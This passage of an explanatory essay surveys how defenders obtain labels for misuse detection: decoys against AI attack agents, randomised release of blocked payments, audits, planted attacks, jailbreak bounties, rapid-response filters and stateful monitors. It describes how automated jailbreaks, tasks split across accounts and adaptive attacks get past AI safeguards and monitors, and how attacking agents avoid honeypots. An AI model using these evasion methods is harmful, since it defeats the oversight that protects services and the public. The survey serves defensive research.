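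The method identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. A separate test identified the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, in 92% of runs with four possible harnesses. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, their names became unreliable, but their writing still helped identify the model. The method can only recognise models whose writing the defender has already collected.

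#### Wasting the attacker's time

Some decoys for AI agents are meant to slow an attack as well as reveal it. They include misleading documents and false leads that send an agent into long, pointless tasks. The security company Tracebit, which sells decoys, tested nine of these against seven models. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they cut the success of attacks by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* recommends combining these decoys with canaries, so that the canary raises the alarm and the decoys give defenders time to respond.

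### Attackers who avoid the bait

A decoy stops producing labels when attackers learn to recognise it. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI agent identified 97% of freely available honeypots when its instructions listed the typical signs, but only 19% without that list. Other researchers have built agents that skip any computer they suspect of being a decoy. *Honeyval* (2026), a test of decoys whose replies come from a language model, lets the attacking agents report a honeypot and leave.

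Most attackers may not take this trouble. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports research by the security companies Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity in which AI models often fell for decoys. If an attacker's agent does avoid everything suspicious, it will miss some real targets, and defenders can encourage this by making real systems look a little like decoys.

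Decoys mostly catch careless attackers, which is a larger problem for labelling. Suppose that 80 of the 100 attackers in the earlier example are careless and 20 are careful. If 24% of the careless ones and 4% of the careful ones touch the decoy, it still catches about 20 people, but 96% of them are careless. A classifier trained on these labels will learn mainly how careless attackers behave.

The same bias distorts measurement. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of careless attackers and 40% of careful ones. Its measured recall would be about 93% among attackers who touched the decoy, but its true recall is 84%. If careful attackers also do the most damage, the defender's estimate will be furthest off for the most harmful attacks. More decoys of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but not more accurate. The defender would need bait that careful attackers also want, or labels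 from a source that doesn't depend on attackers' mistakes.

### Jailbreaks

Decoys are hard to use against jailbreaks because honest and dishonest users share the same interface. A mail provider can create an address that nobody should write to, but an AI developer can't create a question that no honest person would ask, because even requests that sound dangerous can also have legitimate uses.

A developer could offer bait outside the normal chat, such as a supposedly unguarded version of its model, but many honest people would try it out of curiosity. If 20% of attackers and one legitimate user in 1,000 tried it, a service with 10 million users and 100 attackers would flag 20 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Precision would be 0.2%, hardly better than the classifier's.

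Decoys are easier to place around a model than inside a conversation with it. The security company Sekoia ran a fake server for Flowise, a program for building AI agents. One intruder stole the server's login details and tried to misuse its agent. The theft shows this was misuse, so nobody has to guess the purpose of the requests. But this kind of decoy can't catch a customer who jailbreaks a model through their own paid account.

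Decoys can also catch some attacks carried out with a model's help. A user may persuade a model to attack a server by claiming to own it or have permission to test it. If the server is a decoy, its owner knows the claim is false. The writing samples that Pasquini and colleagues use could then suggest which model carried out the attack, and the model's developer could search its records for the conversation. The developer would then have a label for a case its safeguards had let through, which it seldom gets. Decoys would not help with someone who asks how to make a weapon, because that person can use the answer without touching a system that a defender controls.

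## Can defenders create labels through sampling, audits and staged attacks?

Decoys produce a label only when an attacker makes a mistake. Defenders can also create labels when they choose, by releasing some blocked cases, reviewing some allowed ones, or attacking their own systems.

### Releasing blocked payments at random

Blocking payments leaves the next detector with fewer labels to learn from. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes this problem at Stripe, which trained a fraud model and blocked every payment with a risk score above 50. When Stripe trained a new model a year later with the same features and algorithm, the results were much worse.

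The drop was so large because the old model had blocked most of the fraud it could recognise, so the new one learned mainly from the fraud the old one had missed. Thieves do adapt, according to Manapat, but that was not the reason for a drop of this size. A company in this position could easily blame skilled attackers for a problem caused by a shortage of labels.

To get labels for payments it would otherwise have blocked, Stripe let through a random 5% of them and waited to see which ones the cardholders disputed. Each released payment represents 20 that would have been blocked, so Stripe gave it a weight of 20 when measuring the current model and training the next. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because the weight is one divided by the chance of release.

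Suppose a detector blocks 10,000 payments, the shop releases 500 of them, and 300 prove fraudulent. The detector's precision is then about 60%. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved this estimate, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

With a weight of 20, the 300 frauds represent 6,000 frauds among all blocked payments. If cardholders also report 1,500 frauds among payments the detector allowed, there were about 7,500 frauds in total, so recall is 80%.

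Releasing these payments lets through 300 frauds that the detector would have stopped, but it also lets 200 honest customers complete their purchases. Halving the standard error would take four times as many releases and let through 1,200 frauds. A small sample can still correct a large error. In the earlier example, a shop believed that all 1,799 payments it had blocked were fraudulent, when only 800 were. Releasing 5% of them would let through about 40 frauds and give an estimated precision of roughly 44%, with a standard error of five points.

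Stripe could also use the released payments to test other policies, such as a threshold of 62 or a new model. It could apply each policy to the weighted records without trying it on customers.

Thieves complicate the method by retrying. If every attempt had its own 5% chance of release, a thief who tried a card ten times would have a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. The calculation also requires attempts to be independent, and these would not be. Manapat therefore recommends making one random choice per checkout session and applying it to every attempt in that session.

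Randomised release corrects one-sided feedback, but it doesn't make labels arrive sooner. Stripe waited 60 days for disputes to come in before using a payment for training.

### Releasing fewer of the riskiest payments

A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud, so releasing it is expensive and yields little new information. Manapat suggests releasing many payments just above the threshold and very few at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The table applies this approach to the same 10,000 blocked payments, using invented fraud rates.

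| Risk score | Blocked payments | Share that is fraud | Chance of release | Released | Frauds let through | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 5,000 | 40% | 8% | 400 | 160 | 12.5 |
| 70 to 90 | 3,000 | 70% | 3% | 90 | 63 | 33 |
| 90 to 100 | 2,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 10 | 9 or 10 | 200 |

The shop still releases 500 payments but lets through about 232 frauds instead of 300. The standard error rises only slightly, to about 2.3 points.

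Large weights make the results less stable. One honest customer among the ten payments in the last row would lower the estimated precision by two points. Stripe had a more severe version of this problem when it tracked precision and recall over the previous 90 days, because a single released payment could have a weight of 10,000. The figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

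### Why AI developers can't release dangerous answers

A shop can set a budget for the fraud it deliberately lets through, such as $10,000 a month in Manapat's example. No developer could set a similar budget for help with biological weapons, because one success might kill many people.

In the earlier example of AI safeguards, the system refused 500 exchanges in a million, of which ten were real misuse. Releasing 5% of the refused answers would send out 25, including an average of 0.5 cases of real misuse. Over a billion exchanges, about 500 people with harmful aims would get an answer. If the chance of release were lowered to one in 10,000, about one such person would still get an answer.

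The developer would also learn very little in return, because reviewers can already read and label refused requests.

Unfiltered access can count against a company even when the users are its own contractors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report that also downgraded the company's February verdict.

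### Random audits of allowed cases

Defenders can also review a random sample of the cases their detectors allowed, much as Hotmail did with its daily poll of volunteers.

Ruling out rare misuse by random sampling takes many reviews. If a share p of allowed cases is misuse, the chance of finding none in n random reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A defender who finds no misuse in 3,000 reviews can be 95% confident that the misuse rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million reviews. At one minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 25 people.

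When misuse is rare, an audit that finds no missed cases can still leave recall very uncertain. Suppose a monitor correctly flags 270 cases of misuse in a million conversations, and an audit of 3,000 unflagged conversations finds none. The misuse rate among the unflagged conversations could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. That would mean up to 1,000 missed cases, so recall could be anywhere from 21% to 100%.

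These calculations also assume that reviewers recognise all the misuse they see. If labellers recognise only one bot in four, as in the earlier example, 3,000 clean reviews show only that the share of bots is below about 1 in 250. Reviewers' false alarms add work, because someone has to recheck those cases.

The same limits apply when a defender measures false positives. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, one of the language models tested as a monitor flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms per million harmless sessions.

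Reviewers can find more misuse by concentrating on suspicious cases. Suppose the monitor in the example missed 630 cases, and 500 of them are among the 10,000 conversations that scored just below its threshold. Reviewers would find about 100 cases by reading 2,000 of those conversations, but only one or two by reading 2,000 chosen at random from the whole million. The 100 cases would be useful for training, but reviewers would learn nothing from them about the other 990,000 conversations, where the most unusual attacks are likely to be. The defender therefore needs a random sample of those conversations as well.

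### Audits as a condition for automation

Audit results can become outdated because attackers may change their methods. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes that a company should let a detector act alone only while recent audit evidence supports it. The company sets a maximum error rate for each automatic action, such as 2% fraud among automatically approved payments. It audits a random share of payments and uses the results to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. It then adds an allowance for how much the risk may have risen since the audited payments took place. If the total exceeds the maximum, people must review the payments that the detector would otherwise have approved.

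In the best case, when the audits find no errors, the number needed for 95% confidence is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − (α − ρ)),

where α is the maximum error rate and ρ is the allowance for change. With a maximum of 0.1% and no allowance, this gives the 3,000 reviews mentioned above. If the risk may have risen by 0.05 points, the number doubles to about 6,000. If it may have risen by 0.1 points or more, no number of old audits is enough.

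Deng tested the method on past transactions. For one day of online card payments, the system had 6,643 earlier audits to rely on, which were 15 days old on average and had found 85 frauds (1.3%). With a margin for chance, the upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just below the 2% maximum. The system could therefore approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments automatically, and 41 of these (1.5%) turned out to be fraudulent. The calculation did not allow for changes in the fraud rate since the audits. If the company had assumed that the rate might rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the upper limit would have been 0.15 points higher, and the payments would have failed the test.

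In the full test on these payments, the system could automate 84% of decisions with no allowance for new attacker behavior, but only 5% with an allowance of 0.05 points a day. Later labels therefore mean more work for reviewers even if attackers have done nothing new, because the company must allow for the possibility that they have.

Audits use the same reviewers that automation is supposed to free. When the system audited 5% of the card payments, people had to review 27.0% of all payments because there was too little evidence to automate more. That share fell to 23.2% at a 10% audit rate, but rose to 37.6% at a 30% rate because audits then made up most of the reviews.

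The right allowance is a matter of judgement. Deng proves that no method can guarantee a low error rate today using only old labels and current scores. Any set of these records could arise whether all the payments now being approved are legitimate or all are fraudulent. The test used simulated audits and delays, so it doesn't show how well a real fraud team could run such a system.

### Planted attacks

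Defenders who stage an attack themselves know its true label immediately. If a developer sends 200 planted attacks through its own safeguards and the monitor flags 170, recall on these attacks is 85%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. To find 200 real cases through random sampling instead, reviewers would have to read about 222,000 conversations if 900 in every million are misuse.

The defender can also plant difficult attacks, which decoys tend to miss. In the previous section's example, a classifier caught 95% of careless attackers and 40% of careful ones. Planting 100 attacks of each kind would let the defender estimate both rates, but not overall recall, which depends on how common each kind is among real attackers. Overall recall is 84% if one attacker in five is careful, and 62% if three in five are.

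*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* tests a detector on staged attacks. The detector, from researchers at the AI company Reflection AI, is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the company's model. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had already made 15,507 attempts to get the model to carry out 88 harmful tasks, and 8.27% had succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful attempts with the probe running. Only 0.56% of all attempts would have both succeeded and escaped the probe.

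That is a reduction of about 93%, but the improvement is smaller against an attacker who needs only one success. Before the researchers added the probe, at least one attack succeeded on 77 of the 88 tasks. Afterwards, the probe still missed at least one successful attack on 16 tasks. The attacker also received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would work against attackers who could see its verdicts and adjust. Google DeepMind built similar probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that its techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

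### Bug bounties

Developers can also pay outsiders to find weaknesses. OpenAI offers selected researchers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026). Successful entries provide reliable labels because the developer sets the forbidden questions in advance and doesn't have to guess the purpose of the attempt.

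Labels from staged attacks also arrive slowly. In one bounty on Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

A few positive examples can still be useful for training. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes this way to detect spam and dishonesty. On average, the probes performed better when the few positive examples were combined with many negative ones than with an equal number. Negative examples are easy to find, since almost all ordinary traffic is legitimate.

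A bounty in which nobody finds much is harder to interpret. Anthropic later built an automated system, Anvil, to attack the same classifiers. Anthropic reports that when Anvil tried the eight bounty questions on three generations of classifiers, it beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The human testers had therefore missed serious weaknesses, and their lack of success was poor evidence that the classifiers were safe.

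Automation also makes these labels much easier to produce. In a separate test, Anvil needed 435 requests to find a way to make a model leak a substantial part of its internal reasoning, while human experts had needed about 102,200. Real attackers may be more capable than Anvil or these experts. In an earlier version of its safety roadmap, Anthropic said it might in future have to stop people more sophisticated than its bounties and other tests could simulate, such as state-sponsored groups with large teams.

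### Synthetic training data

Reflection AI also used staged attacks to train its probe. An AI attacker starts with a goal, such as stealing passwords, and a description of the computers involved. It sends messages to the model under attack, follows up when it makes progress, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. In a test on 100 harmful goals, it got the model to break the rules on 84 within 256 attempts per goal.

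Even these conversations need labels because, although the attacker's goal is harmful, the model may refuse, or most of the conversation may be innocent preparation. The researchers therefore had a language model divide each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. The same model then judged each chunk by answering a fixed set of questions. If its answers left the result uncertain, the chunk got no label.

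The training data contained just over a million labelled chunks. About a third of the conversations came from the automated attacker, 14% from outside vendors, and the remaining 53% from actual use of deployed systems, so the probe did not depend on staged attacks alone. Its accuracy was still rising at a million chunks, which suggests that more labels would help.

With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and a general-purpose language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The two were nearly equal on whole conversations, where the probe caught 94.1% of the harmful ones and the language model caught 92.6%. So the probe is mainly better at locating the harm within a conversation, which matters if the developer wants to interrupt an attack partway through.

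The comparison may also favour the probe. The same judge labelled the training and test data, so the probe could learn the judge's labelling patterns, including its mistakes, whereas the text monitor had only a written policy.

### How well do staged attacks represent real ones?

At a stricter setting, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful conversations from the automated attacker but only 72.7% of those from actual use. A developer who tested it only on staged attacks would expect to miss about 8% of harmful conversations but would miss about 27% in actual use.

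Training only on staged attacks widened the gap between the probe's performance on staged attacks and on other conversations. The researchers trained two versions of the probe on about the same number of chunks, the first using only the automated attacker's conversations and the second using a mixture of all sources. They scored each on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new staged attacks, the first version scored 0.937 and the second 0.930. On conversations from actual use and from vendors, the first scored 0.698 and the second 0.836.

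Some kinds of artificiality did little harm. In many staged attacks, a language model made up the responses of the computers under attack. A probe trained on these simulated attacks did almost as well on attacks against working computers as one trained on attacks against working computers. Server responses seem easier to fake convincingly than the full range of real users' requests.

Developers can get a more realistic estimate by testing on kinds of attack that they left out of training. Kramár and colleagues did this with long attacks, known jailbreaks and attacks by an automated system. They found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, which testing on more short prompts would not have revealed. But a developer can only hold back kinds of attack it already knows about. Real user conversations can contain other kinds, though the developer can learn from them only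 if its judge labels them as misuse.

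## Do faster updates and linked records make up for late labels?

When attackers find a method that no staged attack has covered, the defender can learn as much as possible from the first confirmed case and update the detector quickly. The defender can also link attempts and combine their evidence, even when the evidence from each one is too weak to justify a block.

### Learning from a single jailbreak

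Researchers keep finding new jailbreaks, which are ways past the safeguards on AI models. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to block each new kind soon after it appears. The defender starts with one jailbreak that worked. A language model summarises its strategy and makes about 1,000 attempts to write similar prompts that apply it to other harmful requests. The defender then retrains the input filter, a classifier that checks prompts before the model answers, on these examples and a set of ordinary requests, and adjusts the filter's threshold to keep refusals close to their old level.

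The researchers tested this on six jailbreak strategies and three language models. After the filter trained on one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks fell more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for variants the filter had not seen. If 48% of attempts had worked before (an invented figure), at most 0.2% of attacks using the same strategies and 3.2% of the variants would work after. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

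When the filter trained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, an average of 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it had the full set of generated examples. Another method, which used a language model to write text patterns that matched the known jailbreaks, also did well on familiar attacks but lost much more of its effect on variants than the filter did. Unlike the synthetic training data in the previous section, the generated examples all start from an attack that has already worked, so the defender doesn't have to guess what attackers will try.

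Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out. In their test, an automated judge did this. A jailbreak that nobody notices gives the developer nothing to train on. The researchers suggest paying people to report jailbreaks, and add that monitoring helps most if the majority of people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to those of real attackers.

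Faster updates make little difference if the developer takes a long time to discover a new jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak works for 30 days before the developer discovers it. Switching from weekly to daily updates cuts the longest time it can work from 37 days to 31, or by 16%. If the developer discovers it within a day, the same switch cuts that time from eight days to two, or by 75%.

The same limit applies to the bank in the earlier payee example, whose detector could take two months to learn to detect a new trick. Daily retraining would reduce this to about 31 days, but the labels take 30 days to arrive, so any further gain would have to come from earlier labels.

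Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response may be inadequate when one harmful answer can do great damage, because the fix then comes too late.

### Updates in practice

A later paper, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), describes a filter that was retrained on new kinds of jailbreak and reached its best performance against each after 2 to 38 update steps, with a median of two. Updates can make a filter forget what it learned before, but this one still scored 85% to 86% on familiar prompts, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The step counts begin once the defender has examples of the attack, so they leave out the time needed to discover it.

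*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes repeated updates to a deployed filter, a small language model that labels each conversation as harmful or harmless. A second system watches live traffic for new forms of jailbreak and new categories of harmful content. A confirmed failure starts a round in which three AI agents prepare an updated filter, and the paper follows six such rounds. Training starts from the current filter, which also helps select the training examples. This focuses the training on cases near the current filter's limits, but it could also pass on a blind spot to its successor.

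In a May 2025 report, Anthropic listed rapid response among its safeguards against help with dangerous weapons, along with real-time classifiers, later review of conversations and a bug bounty. When it announced those safeguards, Anthropic said its approach was to make jailbreaks harder, detect those that still occurred and keep improving the defences. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says the classifiers may change as it learns how they behave in real use. None of these statements shows how many days it usually takes to fix a jailbreak after its first use.

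*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes what a fast update schedule might look like for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. The developer collects jailbreaks from its classifiers, the internet and a bounty, adds them to the training data, and updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for an inexperienced attacker.

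When a daily update can't fix a problem, the plan gives the developer one month to notice that the overall risk is rising and bring it back down, if necessary by restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in for the time a real company would need.

The developer keeps paying testers to attack the deployed system so that it can notice a rise in risk. It measures how long they take to get answers to a fixed set of harmful requests. If the testers need 100 hours in March but only 20 in April because someone has published a new technique, the developer knows that its safeguards have weakened, even if it hasn't found any real misuse. A separate model estimates how many would-be attackers would still give up at the new level of effort.

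This gives the developer an early warning that doesn't depend on late labels, but only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers. The safety case covers people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so it provides little evidence about a well-funded group. Testers who miss serious weaknesses, as Anthropic's bounty hunters did, make safeguards look stronger than they are.

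### Guessing card details across many shops

Linking records can expose attacks that look harmless at any one place. For example, thieves can guess missing card details by attempting payments repeatedly. If they spread the attempts over many online shops, each shop sees only a few failures, much like those of a customer who mistypes a number.

Ali, Arief and colleagues used their own cards to test whether anyone would notice the guessing (*Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, 2016). Mastercard's central network detected it after fewer than ten attempts, even when the attempts came through different shops, but Visa's network did not. Newcastle University's *Six seconds to hack a credit card* (2016) reports that the banks hadn't noticed either.

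A shop could do little about this alone. If it limited the number of attempts, a thief could continue elsewhere. Shops could use 3D Secure, which lets the card's bank check the buyer and see all the attempts on a card, but only 47 of the 389 sites in the study used it. One reason was that up to 43% of American customers abandoned their purchase when the login screen appeared. A shop that used 3D Secure would lose sales, while much of the benefit would go to other shops and their customers. The researchers warned 36 of the vulnerable shops, and four weeks later 28 had made no change.

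Visa has since built a tool called Account Attack Intelligence. Visa says it analyses every payment made on the network without the physical card and looks for the banks and shops where criminals are guessing card details. Visa's spring *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) attributes about $1.1 billion of fraud in one year to earlier guessing attacks. Before blocking an attack, Visa's staff review how the block would affect legitimate payments.

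Losses from these attacks fell 16% in the second half of 2025 from the same period of 2024, according to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026). Visa also blocked 13% more separate attacks over six months, but criminals may simply have tried more often, so the fall in losses is better evidence that the defence works. Neither figure shows how many attacks Visa still misses. Visa (2026) says in its press release that criminals are turning to scams that persuade people to make the payment themselves, which detecting guessing can't stop.

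Network-wide detection can also warn defenders long before the theft. The fall edition of Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) examined card data recovered from two criminal marketplaces. Between 85% and 93% of the exposed accounts were linked to guessing attacks at least 12 months earlier. A bank that learns of the guessing can replace or monitor the card a year before its owner would have any fraud to report.

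### Adding up weak signals

Linking attempts helps because each independent warning sign multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an attacker. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a warning sign is twice as common among attackers as among honest users. Seeing the sign once raises the chance of an attacker only from 1 to about 2 in 10,000. Ten independent signs of this strength raise it to about 9%, and 20 raise it to about 99%. The calculation fails if the signs tend to occur together in honest users, or if the defender has linked unrelated users.

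He and Loh (2026), in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, use this principle at Grab, a company whose services include ride-hailing. They argue that fraudsters can cheaply create many fake customer accounts but have to take the money out through merchants or drivers, whose accounts usually require identity checks. To keep a large operation cheap, fraudsters therefore have to send many fake customers to the same few merchants or drivers.

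The method counts how many of each merchant's customers show a weak warning sign, such as several accounts on one device. In simplified form, it then calculates

z = (k − np) / √(np(1 − p)),

where n is the number of customers, k is how many of them show the sign, and p is its usual frequency. If the usual frequency is 5% and a merchant has 200 customers, about ten should show it. If 60 do, z is about 16, which is far beyond what chance would produce. The full method also adjusts for merchants with few customers, whose percentages vary more by chance.

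He and Loh tested this method, which needs no labels to run, on records of two past incidents. In the first, fraudsters had abused promotional offers. The warning sign alone had a precision of 16%, but when the method flagged only customers of merchants with a z of at least 10, precision rose above 91% and recall was over 99%.

The second incident involved stolen cards, and only 55.9% of the known fraudsters showed the warning sign, so recall could not exceed that. Measured against police records, precision was 17%. But the police had identified only some of the fraudsters, and when the researchers checked other flagged accounts by hand, they estimated precision was at least 87%. A company that relied on the police labels would probably have rejected a good detector.

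The researchers believe Grab can publish the method safely because evading it would force fraudsters to pay for many more merchant accounts. They expect it to work less well where criminals can cash out without identity checks, such as through some cryptocurrency services. Tests on past incidents can't show how fraudsters would respond.

### Linking requests to AI models

Misuse of an AI model often leaves no payment to trace, so a developer has to link requests in other ways, such as by their content. In one case Anthropic investigated, attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, against 30 targets and split the work into tasks that seemed innocent. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

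A stateful monitor does this automatically by judging each attempt together with earlier ones. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works in four steps.

1. An ordinary monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
2. Another model converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar requests get similar numbers.
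3. The system adds the request to the closest group of earlier requests from all users, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
4. If the request is fairly suspicious, or its group has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads it next to the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

Few requests reach the last step, so the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Comparing each request with a limited number of groups also takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request.

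The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and a standard monitor caught 55%, when each wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. When the ratio was ten to one, the stateful monitor caught 81% to 87%, depending on its settings, and the standard monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate.

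The advantage shrinks as the share of harmless traffic grows, and that share is probably much larger on real services than it was in these tests. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations would wrongly refuse something in 14,700 of them.

A campaign also counts as caught in these figures if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even a late one. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, examined timing within single conversations. They gave a monitor credit only if its first warning came between the AI agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. Their best monitors scored 0.95 at separating harmful conversations from harmless ones, where chance would score 0.5. But all 17 monitor versions did poorly at timing when a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking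 parts. A warning that comes after data has been stolen may still provide a label, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

Brown and colleagues found that their monitor caught campaigns about 30% earlier than a standard one. They also had six testers attack it for two months. They had designed the monitor to catch tasks split between accounts, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks because testers reused similar prompts after switching accounts.

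#### The November 2026 test

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor of this design against two automated attacks in November 2026. One was the method that had defeated leading classifiers in February using only allow-or-block answers. Against a standard classifier, this attack succeeded on 77% of 35 harmful requests and the other on 80%. The stateful monitor reduced these rates to 0% and 9%.

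Both attacks work by sending many slightly different prompts, which end up in a few groups. Once the monitor blocks those groups, the attacker gets only "block" answers, so the search can't make progress. This removes much of the attacker's feedback advantage without hiding the monitor's verdicts.

Attacks adapted to this kind of monitor regained high success rates. The researchers built their monitor from general-purpose language models, so models trained specifically for the task might produce different results. They also note that monitors linking requests in other ways may have different weaknesses.

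#### When linking is impossible

Some misuse attempts leave nothing in the records to link them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task, and each part also has ordinary uses. The accounts may belong to three strangers or to one attacker who will combine the answers. If the service's records are identical in both cases, any monitor must treat them the same way, however intelligent it is.

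If attackers can't retry, the defender's best results depend on how honest people use the service. When most honest people who need the restricted parts of the service have established accounts, the defender can keep new accounts out of those parts and inconvenience few honest people. Stricter rules block more honest people along with attackers when many honest users are also new.

Retries make the problem much harder. Sun and colleagues prove that, for any fixed low rate of false blocks, attackers become almost certain to succeed as they retry more. In a simulation, attackers who learned from allow-or-block answers succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for attackers who stuck to one approach. The attackers could use the answers to learn what would pass, but the defender couldn't use them to learn whether its blocks were correct.

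The researchers also tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks. None stopped the attacks without blocking more than 1% of similar harmless requests or more than 0.5% of unrelated ones. They conclude that defenders need something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers.

### Account bans

Bans hinder attackers if new accounts are hard to get. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer temporarily suspends a user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests. If the requests continue, the developer sends a warning and then bans the account. Employees review the worst cases and may report the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name.

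Bans make the other safeguards difficult to test, because testers would spend much of their time opening new accounts. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers keep their accounts, but tell them each time they would have been banned and add a time penalty. A separate group measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of methods that would be illegal to test.

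Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak after 40 hours and would have lost 12 accounts to bans in that time. Replacing the accounts would add 36 hours, for a total of 76, if each took three hours to get, but only 12 minutes if each took one minute.

A ban based on repeated flags can easily hit honest people who use a service heavily. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of an honest user's requests, and the developer bans anyone with three flags. A user who sends 1,000 requests has a 1.4% chance of a ban, but one who sends 10,000 has about an 88% chance. The developer can reduce this problem by considering the rate of flags as well as the count. However, false flags aren't spread evenly across users, and a researcher who studies infectious diseases may trigger far more than most people.

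### Innocent users and privacy

With grouping, someone can lose access because of other people's behaviour. In the version that Sabolić and colleagues tested, once the monitor flags a group as harmful, it blocks every later request in that group. The monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for the standard classifier.

In Brown and colleagues' original design, a language model instead judges each suspicious request separately, using the earlier ones as evidence. Their testers still found that ambiguous requests stayed in the system's memory too long and caused many false positives, so the researchers removed duplicates and showed the model only the most suspicious examples.

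Wrongly blocking a group of requests can also damage training data. If a developer labels every request in the group as misuse, one mistake creates many wrong labels on the same subject, much as spammers do when they coordinate "not spam" votes. The next detector may then learn to block the whole subject, and honest users' requests about it will seem to confirm that it is dangerous.

To link requests, a developer has to store information about many people it has no reason to suspect. Storing it for longer helps the developer catch slow attacks, because if it deletes everything after 30 days, it can't connect a request today with one from two months ago. But longer storage also means more private information that could leak or that the developer could use for other purposes.

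One way to limit this is to work with summaries. Sabolić and colleagues tested a second monitor based on Clio, an Anthropic system for studying how people use its models. The language model that judges each group of requests in this monitor reads neutral summaries instead of the originals. The monitor also reduced the February attack's success to 0%, but adapted attacks defeated it too. The system still had to process the original requests to summarize and group them.

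Identity checks also reduce privacy, since users must reveal who they are. Sun and colleagues note that strong identity requirements reduce access to the service as well. A developer could require identity checks only for its riskiest capabilities, so that people with ordinary requests could stay anonymous.

### Sharing between firms

Card networks can link attempts at different shops because the networks already handle the payments. When criminals launder money through several banks, each bank may see only part of the route. The banks could combine their information, but each has reasons to withhold some of it. A bank that reports a risky customer may have to pay for an investigation, reveal something about its business and lose the customer to a competitor, while the other banks share the benefit.

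*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models this problem. Each bank trains a detector on its own transactions and sends the detector's settings, rather than the transactions, to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the settings into a shared detector and sends it back to the banks. This gives customers some privacy, but the settings can still reveal information about the training data.

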